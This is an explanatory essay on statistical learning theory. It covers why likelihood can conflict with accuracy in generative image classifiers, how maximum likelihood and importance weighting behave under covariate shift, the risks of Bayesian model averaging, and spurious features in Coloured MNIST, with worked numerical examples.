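Logistic regression is sensitive to wrong labels. If a clerk recorded an ill person with a reading of 20 as healthy, that one example would have a log loss of about 38 nats. A few such mistakes would make the fitted line much flatter and could move the boundary.

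### Ten labels and thousands of pixels

With one input, describing the readings and predicting the label are tasks of similar size. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) points out that with images, the label accounts for only a small share of the joint likelihood. A model that ignores the label and gives each of C classes the probability 1/C has a log loss of log C. A perfect classifier has a log loss of zero, so using the label well can improve the log loss by at most log C nats, which is 2.3 nats for ten classes.

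Their main dataset was CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Researchers usually give the likelihood of an image in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability divided by the number of values. Lower figures mean higher likelihood. At 3.5 bits per dimension, a photograph has a negative log-likelihood of 10,752 bits, or about 7,450 nats. Reducing that by 0.1% therefore raises the joint log-likelihood more than three times as much as going from uniform guesses to perfect predictions of the labels.

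This imbalance wouldn't matter if p(x) and p(y|x) had separate parameters, since the learner could then improve each independently. In a generative classifier, both come from the same p(x|y). If the model family can't describe photographs exactly, or training stops before finding the best model in it, a slightly better fit to background texture can raise the joint likelihood more than much worse classification lowers it. The log loss of a confidently wrong classifier has no upper limit, but a model can keep its loss to log C by giving all C classes equal probability.

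Fetaya and colleagues trained flow models, which are neural networks that reversibly transform an image into numbers with a simple distribution, so that the image's likelihood can be calculated exactly. Their basic model was trained on likelihood alone and gave each class its own Gaussian in the transformed space. A second version added a classification term to the training objective, which in effect counted the conditional log-likelihood 3,072 times. A third, the "split" model, reserved a small part of the transformed space for the class and gave extra weight to classification. The researchers also compared plain and reweighted training on PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time.

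| Model on CIFAR10 | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow, reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Flow, split | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood only | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++, reweighted | 85.8% | 3.34 |

For both kinds of model, the worst classifier has the highest likelihood. The gap of 0.06 bits per dimension between the basic and split flow models comes to about 128 nats per photograph, more than fifty times the log-likelihood a perfect classifier could gain from the labels. Choosing between the two by joint likelihood would therefore select the one with 56.8% accuracy.

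The basic model did much better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background. It reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the split model. Fetaya and colleagues attributed the improvement to MNIST images having less variation that is unrelated to their class. Once we know that a digit is a 7, we can predict most of its pixels, whereas a cat can be anywhere in a photograph and in any pose.

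One test of this explanation replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST with greyscale CIFAR10 photographs. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, and a reweighted model still classified 98% of them correctly. But encoding the images now took 4.58 bits per dimension instead of 1.10. Blurring the backgrounds slightly lowered this to 3.30, and blurring them strongly lowered it to 1.67.

In the same experiment, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. On ordinary MNIST, the blends had a much lower likelihood than real digits, so a low-likelihood region separated the classes. On CIFAR10 and on digits with photographic backgrounds, the blends were slightly more likely on average than the unblended images. A learner that relied on low density to locate class boundaries would not have found them in those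 two datasets.

The likelihood also did not reveal wrong labels. If a photograph's log-likelihood is about 14 nats higher with its correct label than with any other, a ten-class model gives that label a probability of 99.999%. But log-likelihoods differ between photographs by far more than 14 nats, so a photograph of a cat labelled "ship" had a likelihood no more unusual than those of many correctly labelled photographs.

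### What later models changed

These results describe models from 2019. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) still reported a conflict between likelihood and accuracy, with models describing images less well as training put more weight on classification.

In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) largely removed the conflict on CIFAR10. Their model learns to turn noise into an image gradually, and takes the label as an input. They trained it to maximize likelihood, with no extra term for classification. It reached 3.11 bits per dimension and 95.04% accuracy, compared with 95.42% for a standard discriminative network. Blends of two photographs had a lower likelihood than the originals, as one would hope.

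A generative classifier can therefore be accurate even though log C is small. A model that describes images well enough can also pick up the few nats that depend on the label. But likelihood is a poor way to choose between models of different kinds. PixelCNN++ trained on likelihood alone scored 3.05 bits per dimension, slightly better than this model, yet classified only a quarter of the photographs correctly. The two results come from different papers, so the small difference in likelihood may not be exact, but the difference in accuracy is very large. The more accurate model was not robust either, despite its accuracy on ordinary photographs, since it was at best slightly better than discriminative networks on corrupted images.

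### A nearly perfect model with a large blind spot

A joint model can be almost indistinguishable from the true distribution and still fail after a small shift. Fetaya and colleagues proved this with a construction of balls and shells in high-dimensional space. The following version has 1,000 dimensions and two equally common classes.

- Class 0 lies in the shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, except for a fraction λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ that lies in the unit ball, inside the shell.
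- Class 1 lies in a distant shell between radius 2 and radius 3, except for a fraction λ₂ = 10⁻⁸ that also lies in the unit ball.

The points in each region are spread evenly. The model q describes class 1 perfectly, but it simplifies class 0 by spreading the points evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1, with no border at radius 1.

This changes very little, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. The ball of radius 1.1 has 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁴¹, times the volume of the unit ball. Spreading class 0 evenly over the larger ball therefore puts almost every point in the shell, where 99.99% of them belong. Since the model is exact for class 1, the divergence comes only from class 0, which is half the data:

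KL(p||q) ≈ ½ [λ₁ log(λ₁ × 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰) + (1 − λ₁) log(1 − λ₁)]

≈ ½ [10⁻⁴ × 86.1 − 10⁻⁴] ≈ 0.004 nats.

Inside the unit ball, however, the model strongly favours the wrong class. The true probability of class 0 there is λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), or 99.99%. But the model puts only a fraction 4 × 10⁻⁴² of class 0 in the ball, compared with 10⁻⁸ of class 1, so its odds in favour of class 1 are more than 10³³ to 1.

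Only 0.005% of the data fall in the unit ball, so the model's accuracy is still above 99.99%. But nearly half the data lie just outside the ball, in a shell 0.1 wide. Suppose a shift multiplies every input by 0.9, as a badly calibrated instrument might. Every class 0 point then ends up inside the ball, where the correct label is still class 0 but the model predicts class 1. Practically all of class 1 stays in the distant shell. Accuracy falls to about 50%, although the rule that connects inputs to labels has not changed.

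This example works with either direction of the KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimizes KL(p||q), although Fetaya and colleagues write KL(q||p) in one passage and the correct form elsewhere. Here KL(q||p) is even smaller than KL(p||q), at about 0.00005 nats. Fetaya and colleagues proved that in a high enough dimension both divergences can be as small as we like while the blind spot remains.

The construction doesn't show that maximum likelihood would choose the flawed model with unlimited data. If the true distribution were also among the candidates, a single example of class 0 from the unit ball would have a log-likelihood 86 nats higher under it than under the flawed model. But only one example in 20,000 is of this kind, so a training set of 5,000 has a 78% chance of containing none. In that case the flawed model has the higher log-likelihood, by about a quarter of a nat.

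## Is maximum likelihood enough when only the inputs change?

The badly calibrated instrument caused a covariate shift, which exposed a small error in the generative model's description of the inputs. A discriminative classifier doesn't model the inputs, so it has a better chance of staying accurate. If its family contains the true p(y|x), and the training inputs vary in every direction that matters, ordinary maximum likelihood handles covariate shift about as well as any method can. But maximum likelihood can choose the wrong boundary, even with unlimited data, if the family doesn't contain the true p(y|x).

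### Why the input distribution can drop out

Researchers call the training distribution the source and the test distribution the target. At a single input x, a model q(y|x) has a higher average log loss than the true p(y|x), and the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. Averaging over the inputs gives

excess log loss = Σ p(x) KL(p(y|x) || q(y|x)).

A covariate shift changes only the weights p(x) in this sum. If the family contains the true p(y|x), that member has zero divergence at every input, so no other member can have a lower total under any distribution of inputs. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, uses this argument to explain why maximum likelihood can adapt to covariate shift without any correction. In a misspecified family, every member is wrong at some inputs, and p(x) determines which errors count most.

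Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed both cases in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He considered methods that multiply each example's log-likelihood by a weight depending on its input. With plentiful data, equal weights are best if the family is well-specified. If it is misspecified, the best weight is the density ratio

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

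where p_S and p_T are the source and target densities. Multiplying the source density by this ratio gives the target density, so the weighted average loss on source data equals the ordinary average loss on target data. This technique, importance weighting, needs no target labels, but the learner does have to know or estimate how common each kind of input is in the target.

### The error that remains with limited data

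Shimodaira compared only weighted likelihoods, and only in the limit of many examples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to finite samples and to every possible algorithm.

Their result uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the average log loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. Let ℓ be the log loss on one example and ∇²ℓ its second derivative with respect to the parameters, taken at the true values. Then

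I_S = E_S[∇²ℓ] and I_T = E_T[∇²ℓ],

where E_S averages over source inputs and E_T over target inputs, with labels that follow the true p(y|x) in both cases. For a model with several parameters, these are matrices with one row and one column per parameter.

With a single parameter, the estimate from n source examples has a variance of about 1/(n I_S), because a sharply curved loss pins the parameter down. A squared error of that size raises the target loss by ½ I_T times as much. With several parameters, the same reasoning gives

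average excess target loss ≈ Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / 2n,

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without a shift, I_T I_S⁻¹ is the identity matrix and its trace is the number of parameters.

Ge and colleagues proved that once n is large enough, the excess target loss of maximum likelihood is, with high probability, at most a constant times Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no algorithm, even one that knows the target distribution of inputs exactly, can guarantee an average excess below Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for every true parameter value in a small region. Maximum likelihood, which uses no target data, is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible, apart from the logarithmic factor.

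Linear regression shows what the trace measures. Suppose y = βx plus noise with variance 1, and x has mean zero. The second derivative of the loss is x², so the Fisher information is the variance of x. If the standard deviation of x is 0.1 in the source and 1 in the target, then I_S = 0.01 and I_T = 1, and the error is 100 times what it would be without the shift. The slope is hard to estimate from inputs that barely vary, and the larger target inputs magnify the error in it. If x were one of ten independent features, and the other nine varied equally in source and target, the trace would be 9 + 100 = 109 instead of 10, so the learner would need about 11 times as many examples for the same accuracy. Logistic regression behaves similarly, except that each input is also weighted by p(1 − p), where p is its class probability.

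Even a feature unrelated to the label can cause this kind of error. Ge and colleagues analyzed a logistic regression with d features in which the target inputs move a distance r in a direction with no effect on the label. The trace grows in proportion to d + r². With 100 features and a shift of 30, it is roughly ten times its value without the shift. The true weight in that direction is zero, but maximum likelihood has to estimate it from the data and produces a small nonzero weight, which the shift multiplies by 30.

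The estimate still improves as n grows, but the proof's guarantee may apply only when n is enormous. For this logistic regression, the threshold is proportional to d⁴(1 + r⁶), or about 7 × 10¹⁶ examples in the case just described, ignoring constants and a logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their general method may not give a tight threshold here.

### Inputs that never vary separately

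The theorem doesn't require a bounded density ratio, so the target can contain inputs that the source almost never produces. It does require that the gradient and curvature of the training loss converge to their averages as data accumulate, that the third derivative of the loss be bounded, and that the training loss have a single minimum. The Fisher information must also be positive definite, which means that moving the parameters in any direction raises the average loss.

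This last condition fails if two features never vary separately in the source. Suppose a dog's shape and the snow behind it are always both present or both absent. The log-odds are a + b₁ × shape + b₂ × snow, so the training likelihood depends on b₁ and b₂ only through their sum. A weight of 4 on shape and 0 on snow fits as well as the reverse. I_S then has no inverse, so Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) is undefined. The guarantee doesn't apply, even if the family contains a classifier that is exactly right for huskies on grass.

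The trace grows without limit as the source approaches this point. An example is a linear regression on two features with variance 1 that are uncorrelated in the target.

| Correlation between the features in the source | Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 100.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000.5 |
| 1 | undefined |

Fifty times as many examples make up for a correlation of 0.99 between the two features, but if the correlation is 1, no amount of data from the same source can separate them.

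Some ties between parameters are harmless. In phase retrieval, where only the square of a linear signal is observable, the parameters β and −β give the same prediction for every input. The loss therefore has two minima, but Ge and colleagues still obtained a similar guarantee because it doesn't matter which one the learner finds.

Ge and colleagues argue that it is becoming more realistic to assume a well-specified model, because large modern models can represent almost any p(y|x). But large models make it harder to satisfy another assumption, that the Fisher information is positive definite. A network with millions of parameters usually has many settings that give the same predictions on all the training data, so its Fisher information is singular or nearly so. Ge and colleagues list the singular case as a problem for future work.

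### When the family is too simple

Suppose patients who take 0, 1 or 2 tablets of a drug have a 10%, 90% and 10% chance of recovery, respectively, because one tablet helps but two are toxic. In the training data, 49% of patients took none, 49% took one and 2% took two. A logistic regression with log-odds a + bx, where x is the number of tablets, is misspecified because its predicted chance of recovery cannot rise and then fall as the dose increases. Another clinic then uses the classifier, and half its patients take one tablet and half take two.

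| Tablets | True chance of recovery | Training share | Unweighted fit | Target share | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 49% | 0.14 | 0% | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.83 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.99 | 50% | 0.10 |

These are the fits with unlimited data. The line fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood has to rise steeply between zero and one tablet, where nearly all the training patients are. Extended to two tablets, it predicts a 99% chance of recovery when the true chance is 10%. The classifier is right for 88% of the training patients but only 50% of the new clinic's, where its log loss is 2.42 nats and the lowest possible is 0.33. More training data would only bring the fitted line closer to this one.

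The density ratios are 0 for no tablets, 0.5/0.49 = 1.02 for one and 0.5/0.02 = 25 for two. The weighted fit therefore depends only on patients who took one or two tablets. A straight line can pass through any two points, so the fit recovers both probabilities exactly, and its accuracy in the new clinic is 90%, the best possible. But weighting for the new clinic makes the model worse on the original population, where its accuracy is only 51%, because it predicts that patients who take no tablets almost always recover.

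A richer family, with an added x² term, would have removed the problem. The log-odds −2.2 + 8.8x − 4.4x² give the right probability at all three doses, and unweighted maximum likelihood converges to them, so it doesn't matter which clinic the patients come from.

*Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) studies models that predict a patient's risk of returning after discharge, trained on patients the hospital chose to discharge. If the risk model is well-specified, the unweighted fit converges to the right risk function. If it is misspecified, which the paper calls common in practice, the function it converges to can depend on the discharge policy that produced the data. The paper proposes correcting for this by weighting patients using their probability of discharge.

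Ge and colleagues confirmed that in some misspecified problems, weighted maximum likelihood reaches the model in the family that is best for the target distribution, while ordinary maximum likelihood never does. Their guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio, and they proved its optimality only for a specially constructed problem. Their theory is therefore much weaker for misspecified models than for well-specified ones.

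### The price of weighting

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few examples. Among 1,000 training patients, about 20 took two tablets, and after weighting these 20 account for half of the total weight. The usual measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals n if all the weights are the same. Here it is 1,000² / 13,010, or about 77, so weighting cuts the sample by a factor of 13. The weighted line is about as precise as one fitted to 77 patients from the new clinic. As *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) points out, any unequal weights lower the effective sample size. The method in that paper therefore limits large weights until a chosen share of the sample size remains.

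When the model family is well specified, weighting adds variance without any benefit. If the drug had no effect and the model used a single recovery rate for everyone, the weighted estimate would have 13 times the variance of the unweighted one, which counts all 1,000 patients equally.

Shimodaira found that the best weights for moderate sample sizes lie between equal weights and the full density ratio. One way to get such weights is to raise the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, a weight of 25 becomes 5. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model at several values of λ and average the predictions, choosing the mixture from the data. They proved that when the model is misspecified, this does as well, in the limit, as the best possible mixture of those fits. When the model is correctly specified, the mixture concentrates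 near λ = 0, the unweighted fit. The user therefore doesn't have to know in advance which case applies, although the proofs cover only least squares with a fixed set of features.

It also matters which inputs are used to compute the weights. Suppose eye colour has no effect on recovery, but the share of patients with blue eyes rises from 10% in the training data to 90% in the new clinic, whatever the dose. Including eye colour in the density ratio multiplies the weight of each blue-eyed patient by 9 and divides everyone else's by 9. The effective sample size then falls from 77 to fewer than 10, with no improvement in the fit. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) instead computes the weights from a summary of the input that keeps what matters for the label. It gives conditions under which this lowers the expected target loss in large samples, even if the predictor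 is misspecified. Such a summary is difficult to find, and one that leaves out something relevant would give the wrong weights.

Learners usually have to estimate the density ratio, which adds another source of error. According to *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), small errors in the weights have only a higher-order effect on the target loss when the family contains the truth. But equal weights would also work in that case, so accurate weights matter more when the family is misspecified, because wrong weights then fit the model to the wrong population.

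*TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) avoids estimating the ratio. It fits the sum of two functions, f + b, to the labelled source data while penalizing large values of b on unlabelled target inputs, then keeps only f. The function b can absorb errors at inputs that are common in the source but rare in the target, so f can fit mainly the target inputs.

For squared error, they worked out what this does with unlimited data. Once b has taken its best value, an error in f at input x counts in proportion to

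p_S(x) p_T(x) / [p_S(x) + λ p_T(x)],

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. As λ approaches zero, this becomes p_T(x), the ideal weight. With λ = 0.1 in the tablet example, it makes each two-tablet patient count about 8 times as much as a one-tablet patient, compared with 24.5 times under full importance weighting. In Yamamoto and Wainwright's regression experiments, the method did better on the target than weighting with the exact density ratio, and it also improved on source-only training for a shifted version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. But the formula gives a weight of zero wherever p_S(x) is zero, so the method can't supply evidence about inputs that are missing from the source.

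All of these methods assume that p(y|x) stays the same. If the drug's toxicity changed between clinics, weighting the old patients by dose would not reveal it. Weights can also have little effect on a network flexible enough to fit every training label.

### Nearly right is not always enough

Large models may be only slightly misspecified, but a slight misspecification can do more than slight harm when only the inputs change, even with unlimited data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) showed this in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* for least squares, which is maximum likelihood when the noise is Gaussian with a fixed variance.

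Their construction needs only two candidate functions. The first is wrong by 0.1 at every input, so its average squared error is 0.01. The second is exactly right on 96% of the source inputs and wrong by 0.499 on the other 4%, so its average squared error is 0.04 × 0.249 = 0.00996. Least squares therefore chooses the second. If the target consists entirely of that 4%, the density ratio there is 25, and the second function's average squared error rises to 0.249, while the first's stays at 0.01.

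In general, if some candidate is within ε of the truth at every input and the density ratio is at most C, that candidate's squared error after the shift is at most ε², but the squared error of least squares can be as large as Cε². So even if large models are approximately well-specified, this helps only if the approximation is good compared with the size of the shift.

Amortila and colleagues also found a method that needs no information about the target. It compares each pair of candidates only on the inputs where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 leaves only the 4% of inputs where the second function is badly wrong (assuming both functions err in the same direction), and the first function has much lower error on those inputs. With unlimited data, the method's squared error is at most a constant times ε², whatever the density ratio.

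This remedy works only if the family contains a candidate that is accurate everywhere. The tablet example has no such candidate, because every logistic curve in the dose is wrong by at least 0.4 at one of the three doses. A learner there would have to know the target or use a richer family.

### Averaging over the models that fit

When several parameter settings fit the data equally well, one could use all of them instead of choosing one. Bayesian model averaging multiplies a prior distribution over the parameters by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution, then averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. A common argument for using it under distribution shift is that models that agree on the training data will disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so the average will be suitably uncertain there.

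*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) found that Bayesian model averaging can be much less accurate than a single model fitted by maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. MAP uses only the parameter setting with the highest posterior density. With the usual Gaussian prior, this amounts to maximum likelihood with a penalty on large weights. On ordinary CIFAR10 photographs, a Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than its MAP counterpart. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate and the MAP network 69%.

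The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every image. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weight that multiplies it never affects a prediction. The likelihood is therefore the same for every value of that weight, which means that the Fisher information in that direction is zero and the weight's posterior is identical to its prior. MAP sets the weight to zero, where the prior density is highest, but Bayesian averaging includes models with weights drawn from the prior. If noise at test time brightens the corners, those random weights start to affect the predictions.

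In a linear regression, this would not harm the average prediction, because positive and negative weights would cancel. Most networks, however, contain units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose such a unit normally receives zero, and brightened corner pixels add a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The unit still outputs zero when the amount is negative but passes on any positive amount, so its average output rises from 0 to about 2, and averaging over models doesn't remove this error.

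Izmailov and colleagues proved the same result for any linear combination of inputs that is constant throughout the training data, even if no individual pixel is constant. They then added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. The noise barely affected MAP but badly degraded the Bayesian average. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. In another MNIST experiment, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing on images with added fog or brightness, while an average of ten separately trained MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

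MAP found a good solution in these experiments, so the model family contained one and misspecification wasn't the problem. MAP's robustness came from its penalty on large weights rather than from the likelihood, which doesn't depend on the weights on dead pixels. The penalty drives those weights to zero, and without it they keep their random initial values. Ignoring a direction that never varied in training is right when the new variation along it is noise, but would be a mistake if that variation carried information about the label.

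The researchers built this preference into a new prior, which gives the first layer's weights little variance along directions in which the training inputs vary little. This prior made the Bayesian networks considerably more robust, especially to noise, and often competitive with the averages of ten MAP networks. But the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP on CIFAR10 photographs with altered contrast. Accurate Bayesian averaging also takes so much computation that most of the experiments used small networks.

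## Does likelihood count against a model that ignores a misleading feature?

A model that ignores a misleading feature has a lower likelihood than one that uses it whenever that feature carries information about the training labels that the core feature lacks. This can happen when the core feature is noisy, meaning it doesn't always match the label. Maximum likelihood can fail in this way even when the model family is correctly specified, data is plentiful, and every combination of features appears in training.

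### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a test, Coloured MNIST, from MNIST's handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. They reversed each label with 25% probability, so a digit's shape matches its final label only 75% of the time. They then assigned one colour, red or green, to each label and coloured most training images to match. Colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training environment (a set of data collected under the same conditions) and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Shape is therefore the core feature and colour the spurious one.

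If a learner pools the two training environments in equal parts, colour matches the label 85% of the time. If the two labels are also equally common, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the class it indicates, and colour gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.67 to 1. The two clues err independently, so we can multiply their odds. The result is 17 to 1 when they agree, and 5.67/3 = 1.89 to 1 in favour of colour when they disagree.

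| Shape and colour indicate | Share of training images | Colour is right, training | Share of test images | Colour is right, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same class | 67.5% | 94.4% | 30% | 25% |
| Different classes | 32.5% | 65.4% | 70% | 3.6% |

The best classifier for the training data therefore always predicts the class that colour indicates, and shape affects only its confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced Coloured MNIST to these two clues and found the same probabilities by minimizing squared error.

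The log loss of this classifier is the weighted average of the uncertainty remaining in the table's two rows, 0.675 × 0.2146 + 0.325 × 0.6450 = 0.354 nats. A classifier that uses only one clue does best by giving the label that clue points to a probability of 0.75 or 0.85, depending on the clue, as in the husky example.

| Clues used | Training log loss | Training accuracy | Test log loss | Test accuracy |
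|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 75% | 0.562 | 75% |
| Colour | 0.423 | 85% | 1.72 | 10% |
| Both | 0.354 | 85% | 1.38 | 10% |

The robust model, which uses only shape, has a log-likelihood 0.208 nats per image lower than the best model's. Over 50,000 training images, the gap adds up to about 10,400 nats, with a standard deviation of about 130 from sampling variation. Over 100 images, it would be 21 nats with a standard deviation of 6. The gap grows in proportion to the number of images, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so maximum likelihood selects the colour-based boundary more reliably as the data increases.

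When the colours reverse, the shape classifier is unaffected. The classifier that uses both clues falls to 10% accuracy, and its log loss is twice that of a coin toss (0.693 nats). The guarantee for covariate shift doesn't apply, because p(y|x) has changed. For an image whose shape and colour disagree, the probability that colour is right drops from 65.4% to 3.6%.

Neural networks come close to these predicted accuracies. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network in the standard way and obtained 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. The training accuracy is above 85%, the highest average that any rule based on shape and colour can reach, so the network had probably memorised some of the reversed labels. The same kind of network trained on greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020),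 a large comparison of training methods, reports a test accuracy of 10.0% for standard training with reversed colours, exactly the predicted value.

### A generative classifier draws the same boundary

A generative classifier that counts how often each shape and each colour occurs with each label would give the same probabilities, 94.4% and 65.4%, because maximising joint or conditional likelihood gives the same result in a well-specified family. Its test accuracy would therefore also be 10%.

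The joint likelihood can penalize the robust model more heavily. The simplest generative model that ignores colour gives red and green the same probability in both classes, whatever the digit. It predicts the labels less well, and also the colours, because it doesn't use the label to predict them. Its average joint log-likelihood is 0.693 − 0.423 = 0.270 nats below the best model's, or about 13,500 nats over 50,000 images.

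The preference for colour thus comes from the training distribution rather than the fitting method. Any method that recovers the true training posterior will produce the same boundary. Other methods may do better or worse on test data, depending on their errors.

An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates this with a continuous core feature that has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The spurious feature is binary and indicates the right class 90% of the time, and the remaining features are noise. At a standard deviation of 0.15, the core feature separates the classes almost perfectly, and LDA did much better than logistic regression on examples where the spurious feature was misleading. At a standard deviation of 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary test data and the misleading examples.

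We can work out how much of this is due to the training distribution by calculating each classifier's accuracy with unlimited data. At a standard deviation of 0.6, a classifier that uses only the core feature is 95.2% accurate. The true posterior, which uses both features, is 97.5% accurate overall but only 84.3% accurate on the misleading examples. Logistic regression converges to that posterior, but LDA treats the two-valued spurious feature as Gaussian and counts it as 4.4 nats of evidence instead of the correct 2.2. This lowers its accuracy on the misleading examples to 63%. At a standard deviation of 0.15, all three classifiers get practically every example right, because the evidence from the core feature nearly always exceeds even 4.4 nats.

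### As the core feature becomes more reliable

We can write the cost of ignoring a spurious feature s when a core feature c is available as

cost = E[log p(y|c,s) − log p(y|c)],

where E averages over the training distribution. This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the label and the spurious feature, given the core feature. As an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, it is positive unless the spurious feature tells us nothing more about the label once we know the core feature. If the model family can represent both posteriors, likelihood therefore counts against the robust model exactly when the spurious feature adds information in training.

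In Coloured MNIST, the likelihood penalty for ignoring colour shrinks as the digit's shape predicts the label more reliably. In the following figures, colour's agreement with the label stays fixed at 85% in training and 10% at test.

| Shape matches label | Cost of ignoring colour, in nats per image | Cost over 50,000 images | Test accuracy using both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.208 | 10,400 | 10% |
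| 90% | 0.104 | 5,200 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.012 | 600 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.0012 | 61 | 99.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The likelihood lost by ignoring colour falls gradually as shape becomes more reliable, but the accuracy jumps when shape becomes more reliable than colour. When shape is more than 85% reliable, it provides the stronger evidence, so the classifier follows it whenever the two disagree. The model that uses colour can therefore have a higher likelihood without having a less robust boundary.

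A classifier can stay accurate after the shift and still give badly wrong probabilities. When shape matches the label 90% of the time, the classifier that uses both clues keeps its 90% accuracy after the colours reverse, but its log loss rises from 0.221 to 0.762, which is worse than giving each label a probability of 50%. A classifier that uses shape alone has a log loss of 0.325 both before and after. Kamath and colleagues give a similar example, where colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The best predictor on the pooled training data makes the same decisions as shape alone, but its squared error is lower in training and higher at test.

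The same trade-off occurs in regression, where there is no boundary and the influence of the spurious feature changes smoothly. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the outcome y equals a core feature x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and the spurious feature x₂ equals y plus noise of variance 1. *Freeze then Train* (2022) calls these two kinds of noise core noise and spurious noise. The least-squares prediction is

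[1/(σ² + 1)] x₁ + [σ²/(σ² + 1)] x₂.

If σ² is 10, the spurious feature gets 91% of the weight. If σ² is 0.01, it gets 1%.

When there is no core noise, the shape-only classifier can bring the training loss as close to zero as we like. Adding colour can't improve on that, but it needn't make the loss worse. Suppose we code each clue as +1 or −1 and give shape a weight w₁ and colour a weight w₂. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out in an equivalent example that every such classifier with w₁ larger than |w₂| makes no training errors. Multiplying both weights by a large number then brings the log loss as near to zero as we like. Likelihood therefore doesn't distinguish between a colour weight of zero and one half as large as the shape weight, and the choice depends on how the learner breaks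 ties. These two classifiers agree on every combination of the clues at test, but they would disagree if colours could be more intense. At three times the usual intensity, colour would override shape in the classifier that uses it.

### Noise that colour can't predict

Noise in the core feature does not by itself make likelihood favour colour. In Coloured MNIST, colour depends on the final label, so it contains information about which labels were reversed. Suppose instead that colour depended only on the digit's original class, matching it 85% of the time. Shape would still match the final label 75% of the time, but the reversals would be independent of colour. Colour alone would match the final label in 67.5% of images, but it would add no information to shape, so the log loss would be 0.562 nats with or without it.

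Ahuja and colleagues call a core feature fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and partially informative otherwise. A fully informative feature can have noisy labels, as long as the noise is independent of everything else in the image. Such noise helps maximum likelihood select the robust model. The best posterior gives the label indicated by the shape a probability of 0.75 whatever the colour, so with unlimited data any weight on colour would lower the likelihood.

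Small samples can hide this advantage. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) trained logistic regression with more parameters than examples on synthetic data with randomly reversed labels. The reversals raised the error much more on the minority groups, where the spurious feature was misleading, than on the majority. More data lowered the error on every group, even with the reversed labels, whereas in Coloured MNIST it would only have strengthened the evidence for the wrong boundary.

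### Are real labels noisy?

Coloured MNIST is arguably unrealistic, because a quarter of its labels are wrong and the colours reveal which ones. People can usually tell a cow from a camel, and Ahuja and colleagues say that most human-labelled datasets have fully informative core features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes perfectly informative core features with imperfect spurious ones as one of the most canonical cases to study.

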